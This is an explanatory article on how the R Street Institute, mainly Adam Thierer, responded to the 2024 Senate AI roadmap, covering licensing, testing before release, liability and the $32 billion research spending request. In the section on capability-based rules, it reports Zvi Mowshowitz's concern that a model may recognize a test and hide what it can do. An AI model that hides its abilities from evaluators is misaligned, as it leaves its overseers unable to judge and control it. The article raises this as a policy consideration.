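# The R Street Institute's response to the 2024 Senate AI roadmap

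## The Senate roadmap and the R Street Institute

On May 15, 2024, four US senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a roadmap for federal policy on artificial intelligence. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, responded mainly through Adam Thierer, a senior fellow. He was glad that the senators had not asked for a licensing system or a new AI regulator, but he dismissed the spending they wanted as pork. Two weeks later, he offered Congress a different plan, a temporary block on new AI rules.

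### How the roadmap came about

Schumer, a New York Democrat, wrote the roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four senators had come together early in the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) and called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Senate bills normally take shape in standing committees, each with its own subject. The group started outside the committees because no single one covers all of AI, and its members described their work as a complement to theirs.

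Schumer announced the effort in June 2023 under the name SAFE Innovation. That summer the group held three briefings for senators. The last was classified, and the group's members describe it as the first classified briefing for the whole Senate solely on AI. Between September 13 and December 6, the group held nine "AI Insight Forums", where the senators moderated discussions among invited executives, researchers, union leaders and advocates. More than 150 people took part in all.

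Much of the press attention to the opening forum was due to its guests, who included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, the president of the AFL-CIO (the main American labor federation) and the heads of several civil rights groups. According to the senators' summary, everyone there agreed that government had an important role in fostering AI while setting guardrails, but the agreement was too broad to show which guardrails they wanted. Each of the other eight forums covered one subject, and those subjects became the chapters of the roadmap. For the forum on AI risks, the senators invited Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who warn of catastrophe from advanced AI, together with Andrew Ng and the investor Martin Casado, who think such warnings are overblown.

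Market-oriented groups also took part. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation spoke at the elections forum, and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute spoke at the workforce forum. Nobody from R Street is on the participant lists, so Thierer judged the process as an outsider.

The format drew complaints from people with different concerns. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024), published by the news site Tech Policy Press, reported that the briefings were off the record. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions the next day. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who had attended the second forum, objected to a year of work behind closed doors. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute,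 called the forums a stalling tactic that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a process dominated by industry. Thierer also disliked the forums, but he had worried that they would produce too much regulation.

### What kind of document it is

The roadmap is 31 pages long. About twenty pages contain recommendations, and most of the rest contain guest lists and summaries of the forums. The Washington Times (2024) reported on the day of release that the senators meant the roadmap to guide committees in writing their own bills and proposed no specific legislation in it. Most of the recommendations are therefore requests to "the relevant committees," and they vary considerably in strength. The senators plainly support a comprehensive federal privacy law and name a few pending bills they want passed, but on contested matters they ask committees to "explore," "review" or "consider."

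The eight chapters cover the following ground:

- Innovation: federal money for AI research, rising to at least $32 billion a year outside defense, and shared computing resources for researchers.
- Workforce: retraining, better data on automation and jobs, and easier immigration for highly skilled workers.
- High-impact uses: the application of consumer protection and civil rights law to AI, with attention to health care, finance, children's safety and self-driving vehicles.
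- Elections: watermarks and other marks of origin for AI-generated election content.
- Privacy and liability: a federal privacy law, and the question of who should answer for harm that an AI product causes.
- Transparency and copyright: disclosure of AI use, the data that developers train on, and protection of a person's voice and likeness.
- Safeguards: testing before release, and a system of rules that depends on what an AI model is able to do.
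- National security: military talent and computing, foreign AI programs, and export controls.

For any of the roadmap's proposals to become law, a committee had to draft a bill and get it through both chambers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) noted that the four senators hoped the committees would do this and aim for bills with broad support in both parties. The firm also warned that there might not be time for a comprehensive AI bill before the Congress ended on January 3, 2025. In *The Road to Regulating AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2024) described the roadmap as a set of initial considerations for the committees and noted that its lack of detail had already drawn criticism.

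A GZERO Media headline called the roadmap *Chuck Schumer's light-touch plan for AI*. In American technology policy, light-touch regulation means that government relies on existing laws and adds narrow fixes where someone has shown a harm. It creates no general AI regulator, and developers need no permission before they release a product. The roadmap partly fits this description. *All-In on AI* (2024), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, interprets it as favoring existing law over one broad new national statute. The paper also notes that the senators did not address the AI laws that states and cities were beginning to pass, including Colorado's, and so left open the question of preemption, the overriding of state and local law by federal law on the same matter. R Street considered this a large omission.

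### R Street and Adam Thierer

Eli Lehrer founded R Street in 2012. The institute argues for free markets and limited government, and its technology staff follow AI bills in Congress and the states. Thierer is a resident senior fellow there for technology and innovation. He had spent his career at organizations with a similar outlook: the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the Progress and Freedom Foundation (where he was president), the Cato Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Adam Smith Institute.

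Thierer had also served on an AI policy commission set up by the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. In its comments on the roadmap, the Chamber pointed out that the senators' request to look for gaps in existing law matched a recommendation the commission had made in March 2023. Thierer had therefore already helped put at least one of the roadmap's ideas before Congress, though the overlap is not evidence that the senators took it from the commission.

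### R Street's position before May 2024

Eight weeks before the roadmap appeared, Thierer (2024) summarized his position in *White House Overreach on AI*, his testimony to a House oversight subcommittee on March 21, 2024. He asked Congress for a national framework with four elements.

He wanted flexible standards that companies, agencies and outside groups negotiate together and revise as the technology changes. His model was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He also wanted Congress to work through existing agencies, sector by sector. By his count, the federal government employed 2.2 million civilians in 436 departments, and many of these departments could already act against a harmful AI product by ordering a recall or enforcing laws on deceptive practices or civil rights. Courts could deal with harms that nobody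 had foreseen. Third, he wanted federal law to preempt state and local laws, because he expected those laws to multiply and impose conflicting mandates. His fourth request, which he called the most important, was that government not treat new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent."

Licensing is the clearest example of what he meant by that phrase. Under a licensing rule, a developer needs the government's approval before building or releasing an AI system, so the developer has to show that the system is safe. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who recalls that Altman had proposed to the Senate an American or global agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke licenses. Thierer and Neil Chilson published an essay against AI licensing in June 2023, within weeks of Altman's appearance.

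Most of the argument came from two R Street policy studies from the spring of 2023. Thierer cites *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* for the view that Americans should be free to try new technology without asking permission, and *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* for the preference for negotiated standards over mandates. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had been urging lawmakers to regulate what AI systems do rather than how developers build them. R Street published an essay by Thierer on this principle on June 21, 2023, the day Schumer presented SAFE Innovation.

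By February 2024 Thierer had gathered these points into ten principles for a new House task force on AI, which Obernolte co-chaired. One was that Congress should split AI policy into small pieces and pass the popular ones, such as privacy and driverless cars, separately, because a single bill covering everything was "a recipe for legislative failure." In another, he warned against requiring every algorithmic system to be explainable.

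The evidence for this is mostly historical. Thierer told the House that in the 1990s Congress and the Clinton administration let internet companies start up without prior approval and dealt with problems as they arose, while Europe chose detailed mandates, and that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies are now American. The count shows American dominance but not that regulation caused it, since American firms also had more venture capital and a large home market with one language. Thierer did not try to separate these factors in his testimony. His claim about the stakes is easier to accept. He said Washington would have seen it as a "Sputnik moment" if a Chinese company had released the first product like ChatGPT.

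R Street still had its own reasons to want legislation. Much of the March testimony attacked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Thierer objected that the order turned the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to encourage production, into a tool for restraining AI developers, and that it pushed the Federal Trade Commission toward a new regulatory regime that Congress had never authorized. Another president could cancel the order, as Thierer noted, but only a statute would give companies stable rules. Preemption also needs a statute, so a Senate process that produced no legislation would leave both requests unmet.

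### What Thierer feared from the Senate

James Pethokoukis interviewed Thierer the week after the roadmap came out, in *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*. Thierer began with the May 2023 Senate hearing where Altman testified beside Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry. He called the period "dark days" and remembered senators praising both men for proposals that included national and international regulators, general licensing, new liability schemes and "nutritional labels" for AI. Two months before the hearing, Musk and many others had signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development.

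To Thierer, the Insight Forums looked like a way to turn alarm about AI into law. The majority leader seemed to be shifting authority from the committees to the Senate leadership, whose message Thierer paraphrased as "we're going to dictate AI policy and we're really scared." He added that committee members resented this. At the end of the year he still found the arrangement odd, saying on a Lawfare podcast that it was "pretty unusual" for the Senate to take the lead.

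Thierer was writing after an outcome he liked, and people in that position tend to remember the past as worse than it was. But he published an essay against licensing in June 2023, so at least his fear of a licensing regime came before that outcome.

When asked why the feared proposals had not appeared, Thierer gave two reasons. He thought senators had come to see AI as a contest with China and other states that were spending heavily on it, and he guessed that people in the Pentagon had privately told them so. He also thought senators had grown tired of predictions of human extinction. The roadmap supports the first reason reasonably well, since the senators mention the Chinese Communist Party when they discuss self-driving vehicles, social scoring and the energy that AI consumes.

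The second reason fits less well. Thierer also wrote a short overview of the roadmap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizing it in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, reports that Thierer was happy that the roadmap did not mention what he called "existential risk lunacy" by name. The phrase "existential risk" is missing from the recommendations, but on the first page of their introduction the senators list "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" among the reasons they formed the group. In the national security chapter, they also ask committees to estimate how likely artificial general intelligence is and how large its risks would be.

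## What R Street welcomed and disputed on regulation

Two summaries by other people are the main record of Thierer's view of the roadmap's regulatory proposals. He wrote a short overview soon after the senators released the roadmap and promised a longer report. The Competitive Enterprise Institute cited him the following week in *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, and Mowshowitz went through the overview point by point.

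According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group in Washington, Thierer pointed out that the senators had largely avoided three ideas from earlier debates: a broad AI regulator, mandatory licensing and mandatory audits. The group called this a positive development, and Thierer evidently agreed, since he told Pethokoukis the same week how much he had feared the opposite.

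Other free-market writers read the roadmap the same way. The John Locke Foundation quotes John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, who was pleased that the senators had not endorsed research pauses or complex licensing systems. Reason's *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* notes that the roadmap imposes no new regulations and contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act.

The AI Working Group addresses both audits and release decisions. It asks committees to support the development of "commercial AI auditing standards," but not to require audits. It also encourages companies not to release systems that fall short of industry standards, with no penalty for releasing them.

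According to Mowshowitz's summary, Thierer agreed that it made sense to put off the hard decisions. He liked the idea of a public awareness campaign about AI, which surprised Mowshowitz. He especially praised a proposal for the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to study federal laws and rules that affect AI innovation. But he thought the senators had done too little to remove barriers in existing laws, regulations and the courts, and he wanted Congress to limit the executive branch's discretion over AI.

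Mowshowitz found this inconsistent because Thierer seemed to be citing existing law as a reason to reject new rules while also calling for much of that law to be eliminated. The two positions can be compatible, since a person can want civil rights law to apply to AI and still think that some medical device rules are out of date. But Thierer would have to say which laws he wanted to eliminate. Three weeks later, he asked Congress to require 439 federal departments to look for such laws.

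Thierer and Mowshowitz also disagreed about open-source models, which developers publish so that anyone can download and modify them. Thierer was happy that the roadmap contained nothing against them. Mowshowitz replied that this was true only if one did not think the proposals through. The senators asked committees to work out when, "or if," the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems, and when a system would be dangerous enough in an adversary's hands to count as classified. A developer could not publish a model subject to either restriction. Mowshowitz was right about that consequence, but the senators asked only for frameworks, so Thierer also described the text accurately.

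### The argument for light-touch regulation

Part of Thierer's argument is that American law already covers most of the harms people fear from AI. In *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, which the R Street Institute published on May 29, 2024, he wrote that existing law applies to AI practices that violate civil rights, consumer protections, intellectual property or national security, though he did not discuss the roadmap. *Adam Thierer Testimony*, his 2025 statement to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also lists product defect law and the common law. During the Biden administration, the heads of four major agencies likewise declared jointly that they would use their existing authority on automated systems, and the attorney general of Massachusetts took the same position on state law in 2024.

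These statements show that the laws apply, but a regulator also has to be able to detect a violation. Rumman Chowdhury, then the US science envoy, told Roll Call in *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) that people are denied jobs because of ratings that an AI system helped produce. Civil rights law forbids a discriminatory rating, but an applicant may never learn that a system produced one. The senators wrote that an opaque system "may be unacceptable" where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, and they wanted regulators to have access to the information they need for enforcement. Thierer also accepts that Congress should fill gaps in existing law with targeted remedies, so on this point the two sides differ mainly over how many gaps there are.

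Existing law is a weaker answer to harms that nobody could repair afterwards. Kevin Frazier raised this with Thierer in *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), a Lawfare podcast from December. Frazier said that people who worry about extinction may grant that the odds are very low and still think the stakes justify attention. Thierer answered that such concerns were hypothetical and had "no basis in reality." His answer rejects the estimate of the odds but does not explain what policy should do about a small chance of an enormous loss.

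Thierer also argues that early rules do the most damage to small companies and open-source developers. The concern is reasonable, since large companies can usually spread compliance costs over more revenue, but how much it matters depends on whom a rule covers. One of his main targets was SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful "frontier" models, which it would have identified partly by the computing power used to train them. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks small companies were worrying about the wrong thing, because a bill aimed at frontier models would not apply to most of them. He expected them to have more trouble with the senators' suggestion that companies take "reasonable steps" to consider risks to children, which could apply to ordinary products.

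Thierer said on the podcast that SB 1047 would have been devastating for open-source developers in particular. This version of his argument is better because a rule that binds only the developer of a free model can still hurt small firms that build on it.

Thierer also raised competition with China when he testified on June 4 to the Joint Economic Committee, chaired by Heinrich, one of the four senators who wrote the roadmap. "If fear-based policies impede America's AI development and diffusion, then China wins," he wrote in the *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2024). He noted that China aims to lead the world in advanced computing by 2030 and has the talent, data and resources to try.

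Thierer supports his claim that regulation holds back an industry by comparing American and European internet companies, but that comparison is weak evidence of how a testing rule for a few powerful models would affect a race with China. Some restrictions might even help the American side, which is why the senators raised export controls. The Future of Life Institute, in *Turning Vision into Action*, its June 2024 response to the roadmap, sees racing itself as part of the danger. It describes large technology companies as caught in an "out-of-control race" toward riskier systems and calls regulation of the highest-risk systems urgent.

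### Five regulatory requests

Many of the senators' requests could lead to new rules for AI companies, and five relate closely to R Street's argument. In the two summaries, Thierer comments directly on only one of the five, the review of uses to limit or ban, so the right-hand column below is an inference from what he wrote about AI policy in general.

| What the senators asked committees to do | Thierer's reported comment | What his general position implies |
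|---|---|---|
| Review whether uses besides social scoring should be "extremely limited or banned" | Singled out as troubling | Opposed, unless someone has shown a harm that existing law misses |
| Consider whether AI needs new or clearer liability standards | None on the request itself, but he worried about Section 230 | Opposed to open-ended liability; clarifying current law may be acceptable |
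| Consider a coherent approach to public transparency requirements | None | Acceptable if narrow |
| Consider a risk regime based on what AI systems can do | None | Opposed if it leads to binding rules on models |
| Develop a framework for when to require evaluation before release | None | Opposed if a regulator can block the release |

The senators wanted committees to consider banning social scoring, which is the rating of people by their behavior. Mowshowitz also disliked the open-ended review of further bans. He thought banning particular uses would cause a lot of trouble without solving the real problems. Thierer's concern is harder to explain, because he wants government to regulate what AI does and not how models are built, and a ban on a use fits that approach. He is probably worried that a committee looking for uses to ban could act before anyone had shown a harm.

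On liability, the senators asked whether developers, companies that deploy AI and end users should face additional standards when they cause harm, or whether current standards only need clarifying. They did not say what would count as harm. Thierer's May article opposes "open-ended algorithmic liability" without defining it, but his later criticism of a 2026 draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn shows the kind of law he has in mind. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, quotes him as saying the bill would invite "an unprecedented wave of lawsuits." He accepts ordinary lawsuits under product defect law and the common law.

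Mowshowitz reports that Thierer also treated damage to Section 230 as a major danger. This 1996 law protects online services from most liability for what their users post. The senators had not proposed to change it, and Mowshowitz did not see why it would become a problem in practice.

Thierer and the senators were closest on transparency. In his May article, Thierer named transparency and education measures as less restrictive alternatives to regulation, and the senators said that any disclosure rules should not inhibit innovation. They would probably have disagreed about explainability, the requirement that a company be able to explain how its system reached a result. Thierer had warned in February against demanding this of every system. The senators asked committees to explore "if and when" it might be necessary, and suggested that it could be one of the case-by-case requirements on high-risk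 uses.

### When a test becomes a license

The request on evaluation before release is the least clear. The senators wanted committees to specify "what circumstances would warrant a requirement" to evaluate a model, but they did not say who would evaluate it. Mowshowitz writes that the developer could test its own model, as SB 1047 would have required, or that the government or an outside group such as the evaluator METR could test it.

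A law can require a company to test a model without requiring a license to release it. Suppose a company must test whether its finished model could help someone make a biological weapon. If it runs the test, publishes the results and then decides for itself whether to release the model, it has not needed anyone's permission, though a court might later punish it for a false report or a reckless release.

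If an outside group tests a model and the company only has to publish the findings, the company still makes the release decision. If a rule instead forbids release until an approved evaluator is satisfied, the evaluator has a veto, and the government shares that veto if it chooses the evaluators or sets the standard. Brookings proposes a system of this kind in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. Independent auditors would examine each frontier model against standards from a neutral technical agency, and a government body would issue a license based on their work. An audit would count as approved if a set time passed after its submission, which would limit delay, but the developer would still need a license.

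Government testing becomes licensing only when the developer has to wait for an agency's approval. The agency could instead test a model and give advice that the developer is free to ignore.

This matches how Thierer talks about the subject. In May he objected to making innovators get a "permission slip" from bureaucrats, and on the podcast he described the licensing ideas of 2023 as an "FDA for algorithms," after the agency that approves new drugs before companies can sell them. By that standard, a testing requirement is licensing only if a company must pass an outside test before release.

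Thierer might not accept every test that falls short of a license. He attacked a Biden official's call for "an army of auditors" and warned that many layers of oversight could together ruin developers. He would probably object to a mandatory audit for the same reasons, even if it could not stop a release. The voluntary approach that the senators proposed directly to companies is closest to his own preferences. It asks companies to test their systems in detail and hold back any that fail industry standards. According to Brookings, Illinois has since gone further by enacting the first requirement for annual third-party audits of large AI models.

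### Rules based on capabilities

A testing requirement has to specify which models it covers. The senators had heard proposals to sort AI systems by the computing power behind them, their size or their use. They preferred a regime based on the systems' capabilities and updated regularly as research advances.

Mowshowitz defends this choice. He thinks it is an easy mistake to classify a model by its declared use. If a company sold a model as a chemistry tutor, for example, this approach would treat it as an education product even if it could also design a nerve agent. He also welcomes the senators' suggestion that committees use proxy measures when tests cannot measure a capability directly.

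He himself worries that tests will miss dangerous abilities. Testers may write poor prompts, or fail to give a model the tools and extra training it needs to succeed. A model may recognize the test and hide what it can do. It may also do something dangerous during training, before testers run any pre-release test. For the most powerful models, he would therefore combine tests with other methods and a great deal of caution.

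Thierer prefers to regulate results. On the podcast, he repeated Obernolte's reasoning that lawmakers can get lost in what happens inside a model and may be unable to tell in advance where the harm will come from. These reasons do not entirely rule out capability tests, which examine a model's outputs and can ignore its inner workings. But Thierer resists judging a model before it has hurt anyone, as these tests do.

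Thierer and Mowshowitz both doubt that anyone can reliably predict what a model will do. Thierer takes this as a reason to wait and respond to actual harms, while Mowshowitz concludes that developers should be more careful before release. Waiting is the better policy if society can correct the damage but much worse if it can't, so the choice depends largely on how likely irreversible harm is, a question Thierer mostly dismissed.

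### Critics who wanted more

Many civil society groups disliked the roadmap for the same reason that Thierer liked it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told The Hill that she saw few legislative proposals in it but "a lot of 'send to committee to consider.'" The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024), published the day the roadmap was released, called it a plan for developing AI and "not a meaningful roadmap to actually regulate AI."

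Critics mainly objected that the senators had neglected harms already taking place. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and had attended the opening forum, said that the emphasis on innovation and industry overshadowed these harms. Chowdhury, another guest at that forum, thought the senators should have addressed AI in criminal justice and apps that track women's health and access to abortion, but she conceded that they were unlikely to have advanced specific legislation in an election year. A group of nonprofit and academic organizations responded with a "shadow report," which Hendrix (2024), in *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*, describes as a collection of research and policy proposals from civil society and academia, intended as a counterpoint to the senators' work.

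These critics are harder for R Street to answer than the people who warn of extinction. Thierer usually complains that regulators act on hypothetical fears, but losing a job opportunity to a faulty rating is a real harm. By his own standard, a demonstrated harm justifies a narrow fix if existing law does not cover it. He would have to show, case by case, that existing law covers such harms, and the general list of statutes in his testimony does not show this.

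Groups concerned with catastrophic risk were disappointed too. The Center for AI Policy complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that the roadmap "has no destination." Mowshowitz shares much of its concern about advanced AI but was more hopeful, because he found most of the policies he cared about somewhere in the roadmap, including export controls and safety tests before release. He considered the roadmap a win, or at least not a loss.

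## The $32 billion a year for AI and the objections to it

The spending target was the most definite of the roadmap's recommendations. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wanted federal spending to reach "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible. Because the regular budget process might take years to get there, the senators also asked the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency appropriations, which Congress provides outside that process, to make up the difference in the meantime. The Computing Research Association (2024), in *Bipartisan Group of Senators Release Legislative Roadmap Report on Artificial Intelligence Policy*, noted that research received more attention in the roadmap than any other subject.

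Some press accounts got the timing wrong. Fortune ran an Associated Press story, Jalonick's *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (2024), under a headline that gave the sum as $32 billion "over the next three years." That would be about $11 billion a year, a third of what the senators wanted. The Hill and Brookings, in *What to make of the new AI Roadmap* (2024), wrote that spending would reach $32 billion by 2026, but the senators set no date.

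### Where the figure comes from

The 2026 date comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created through a 2018 defense bill. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. According to The Washington Times, the commission's final report in 2021 called for the government to double its AI spending every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The money would go to many agencies, support individual researchers and triple the number of federally funded AI research institutes. As of the roadmap's release, Congress had ignored the recommendation.

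Mowshowitz says the commission proposed $8 billion for fiscal 2024, $16 billion for 2025 and $32 billion for 2026, and refers readers to the roadmap's appendix. These amounts fit the yearly doubling, which would have started from $2 billion in fiscal 2022. They total $56 billion over three years, so the Associated Press headline does not match the commission's plan either. Fiscal 2024 was already more than half over when the roadmap came out. Mowshowitz thought the senators had turned a gradual increase into a request for the full $32 billion immediately.

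The senators did not say how much the government was already spending, so nobody could tell from the roadmap how large the emergency bill would have to be. They did list what it should pay for:

- AI research across the civilian science agencies, including work on making AI systems transparent and secure, and an effort to put government data into a form that AI systems can use.
- Programs in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 that Congress had approved but not fully funded.
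- Research on designing and making advanced AI chips.
- The National AI Research Resource, which gives academic researchers access to computing power and data.
- "Grand challenge" programs that reward teams for solving hard technical problems.
- Testing facilities at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its AI Safety Institute, and overdue work on its buildings.
- Staff and software for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.
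- Robotics, new materials, election security and modern computer systems for federal agencies.

None of these items has its own dollar amount. The senators apparently took the total from the NSCAI and wrote a separate list to go with it, and Mowshowitz read the proposal the same way. Ambrose (2024) pointed out in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* that some of the money would go to priorities broader than AI research, such as the CHIPS and Science Act.

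Defense spending would be in addition to the $32 billion. The senators listed twelve defense priorities, including military supercomputing and tools for testing whether AI models increase nuclear risks, but gave no total for them. Schumer told reporters that Congress would probably have to spend as much on defense as on the civilian side, according to Roll Call (2024). That would bring the total to about $64 billion a year.

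### What R Street said about the money

There is little evidence of R Street's view of the spending. In his summary of Thierer's overview, Mowshowitz writes that Thierer noticed a lot of "high-tech pork (e.g. industrial policy)." Industrial policy means government support for particular industries or technologies. The word "pork" may be Mowshowitz's own, since he also uses it for several items on the list. He could not find the longer report that Thierer had promised. No R Street text that criticizes the $32 billion figure itself has been found, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute cites Thierer only on regulation.

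Thierer had a good opportunity to discuss research funding in his June 2024 testimony to Heinrich's committee, but the agenda in his written statement does not include it. In a footnote he cites a news story about Rounds making the case for heavy AI spending on weapons and health care, but he uses it to support a point about savings in federal health insurance. His spoken opening statement also left out research funding, according to the transcript, which the Joint Economic Committee (2024) published as *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*. He evidently did not consider it a priority, but the omission does not show that he opposed the $32 billion figure.

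R Street's allies were more explicit. They made three different objections, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

### Private companies already invest enough

Reason found it odd that both parties wanted to spend the money when Goldman Sachs expected private spending on AI to reach $200 billion by 2025. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board made a similar point in *The AI Pork Barrel Arrives* (2024), citing a different Goldman forecast of $82 billion in American private investment in 2025, more than twice as much as in China. Schumer had said that AI was hard to regulate because it was changing so quickly, and the board asked why such a fast-moving industry needed a subsidy.

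The two forecasts differ mainly because Goldman's $200 billion, published in August 2023, was for the whole world. Reason compared an American budget request with this figure without mentioning that it was global.

Actual investment was well above the forecast. In October 2025, companies told investors to expect capital spending for the year of about $125 billion at Amazon, $91 billion at Alphabet and $70 billion at Meta. Not all of that was for AI, but much of it went to data centers and chips, and these are only three companies. In February 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion for that year. Narrower measures are much smaller. West (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites a CNBC report that data center deals reached a record $61 billion in 2025.

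The free-market writers were right that AI companies would not run short of money. But companies mostly fund work they can profit from, and have less reason to fund basic research that competitors can also use. In *AI innovation*, deBlanc-Knowles and Pan (2026) attribute America's lead partly to decades of federal investment in such research. Their brief is part of the Atlantic Council's *Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose honorary co-chairs included Todd Young, so it is not an independent check on the roadmap. The history they describe is a good reason to keep funding basic research, but it does not show that $32 billion is the right amount.

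Academic computing is a stronger case for public spending, because private spending may make it harder for university laboratories to study the most capable systems. Companies can spend tens of billions of dollars on chips and offer salaries that universities would struggle to match. The National AI Research Resource is meant to help with this. It had support from groups that agree on little else, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the consumer group Public Knowledge.

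The government also needs its own staff and equipment to test AI models, since it cannot rely entirely on what developers report. Mowshowitz agreed with the Journal that Washington did not need to subsidize most of AI, but he made an exception for safety work, where he expected companies to invest too little. He described NIST's safety efforts as severely underfunded. This matters to R Street too, because NIST needs experts to maintain the voluntary guide that Thierer favors.

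### The comparison with China

Schumer's main argument for the money was competition. If China invests $50 billion "and we're going to invest in nothing," he said when he presented the roadmap, "they'll inevitably get ahead of us." In *Bolstering U.S. AI Superiority*, an Aspen Institute paper, Ritchie Frierson (2024) warned that this view can be misleading. Schumer was comparing public budgets, and most American investment in AI is private. The United States was also already spending money on AI, since the senators themselves wrote of "current spending levels."

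The Journal's confidence also proved partly misplaced. In June 2024 Thierer told Congress that American developers were still in the lead. Ten months later, in *DeepSeek* (2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee, he said he was "stunned" by how fast China had caught up. China had done so despite a large American advantage in private investment.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models prompted the hearing, grew out of a hedge fund, so its success is poor evidence that government budgets decide which country leads in AI. Competition with China is a better argument for particular items on the senators' list than for the full $32 billion a year. One such item is staff to enforce export controls, which no private investor will pay for.

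### Government will spend it badly

Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance went through the list in more detail than the other free-market critics. In *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap*, Londoño (2024) concluded that most of the items would be a poor use of taxpayers' money and pointed to "the repeated failures of industrial policy." An earlier paper from the Mercatus Center, where Thierer used to work, made the same complaint about plans to support semiconductors, 5G and AI, citing industrial policy's "checkered history."

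Londoño preferred that Congress restore full expensing, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of domestic research in the year it spends the money. Since 2022, American companies had been required to spread that deduction over five years. Mowshowitz also wanted full expensing restored, explaining that under the five-year rule a startup that was losing cash could look profitable to the tax authorities and owe tax.

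Full expensing lets companies choose the projects, so officials don't have to pick winners. But a deduction helps only businesses that pay tax on their profits, now or later. It does nothing for a university or NIST, so it can't replace the parts of the list that have the best claim to public money.

Londoño accepted some spending. The Alliance was willing to fund better government data systems and AI tools that search federal law and procurement rules for waste, because it expected these to save money later. Thierer would probably agree, since his June testimony praised Ohio for using an AI tool to remove 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation.

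Some critics on the left also doubted that the money would be well spent, but for a different reason. In the Open Markets Institute's *Senator Schumer's New AI Roadmap Falls Short*, Barry Lynn complained that there was no guarantee the money wouldn't go to the corporations that already dominate AI. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West told Miller and Hendrix that it could further concentrate power in the companies that supply AI infrastructure. Even funding for academic computing could have this effect if the government buys the computing from the large cloud providers.

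Other groups that favor innovation were friendlier to the spending. The American Enterprise Institute's blog post on the roadmap, *Charting a Bipartisan Course* (2024), mentions the importance of strategic investments. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation welcomed the investment too, but thought Congress also needed a plan to get businesses and agencies to use AI.

The objection is more convincing for some items than for others. A science agency can award research grants through open competition and expert review, and a prize pays only for results. Support for chip manufacturing is much closer to what the critics mean by industrial policy. The senators did not specify how much each item should get, so, as Mowshowitz noticed, Congress could have followed their advice and still spent most of the $32 billion on semiconductors. He also expected the grants and loans for small businesses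 to be wasted, along with attempts to spread AI research across all 50 states.

### The emergency route

Emergency appropriations let lawmakers fund something without cutting other spending to pay for it. A 2023 law capped most of the regular budget for fiscal 2024 and 2025, and money that Congress labels as an emergency does not count against such caps.

Reason described the proposal as deficit spending and quoted the leaders of the NSCAI, who had written that this was "not a time for abstract criticism of industrial policy or fears of deficit spending." The Journal wrote that spending an extra $32 billion a year on Navy ships would deter China better. Mowshowitz mocked the emergency label because the next fiscal year was less than five months away and Congress could have put the money in the regular budget. He was not worried about the cost, though, because he expected sensible investments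 in AI to pay for themselves through economic growth.

The best argument for emergency funding is that AI changes faster than Congress usually passes budgets. That might justify emergency money for testing a new model for dangerous abilities, but not for NIST building repairs that the senators themselves said had been waiting for years. Research programs also need steady funding, and a laboratory that hires people with one-time money may have to let them go when the money runs out.

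### What Congress did with the request

Roll Call reported that Senator Schumer planned to meet House Speaker Mike Johnson, who he thought was very interested, and that Senator Young expected House members to receive the roadmap well. But the 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without enacting an emergency appropriation for AI or the CREATE AI Act, which would have put the National AI Research Resource into law.

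The regular budget did not make up the difference. In March 2025 Congress funded the rest of the fiscal year with a continuing resolution, a law that keeps most agencies near their previous level. The NSCAI had wanted $32 billion for AI alone in fiscal 2026. For that year Congress gave the National Science Foundation, a main source of federal money for academic computer science, about $8.75 billion for all fields of science, slightly less than the year before. Agencies pay for much of their AI research out of such general budgets, so no single appropriation can be compared with the $32 billion.

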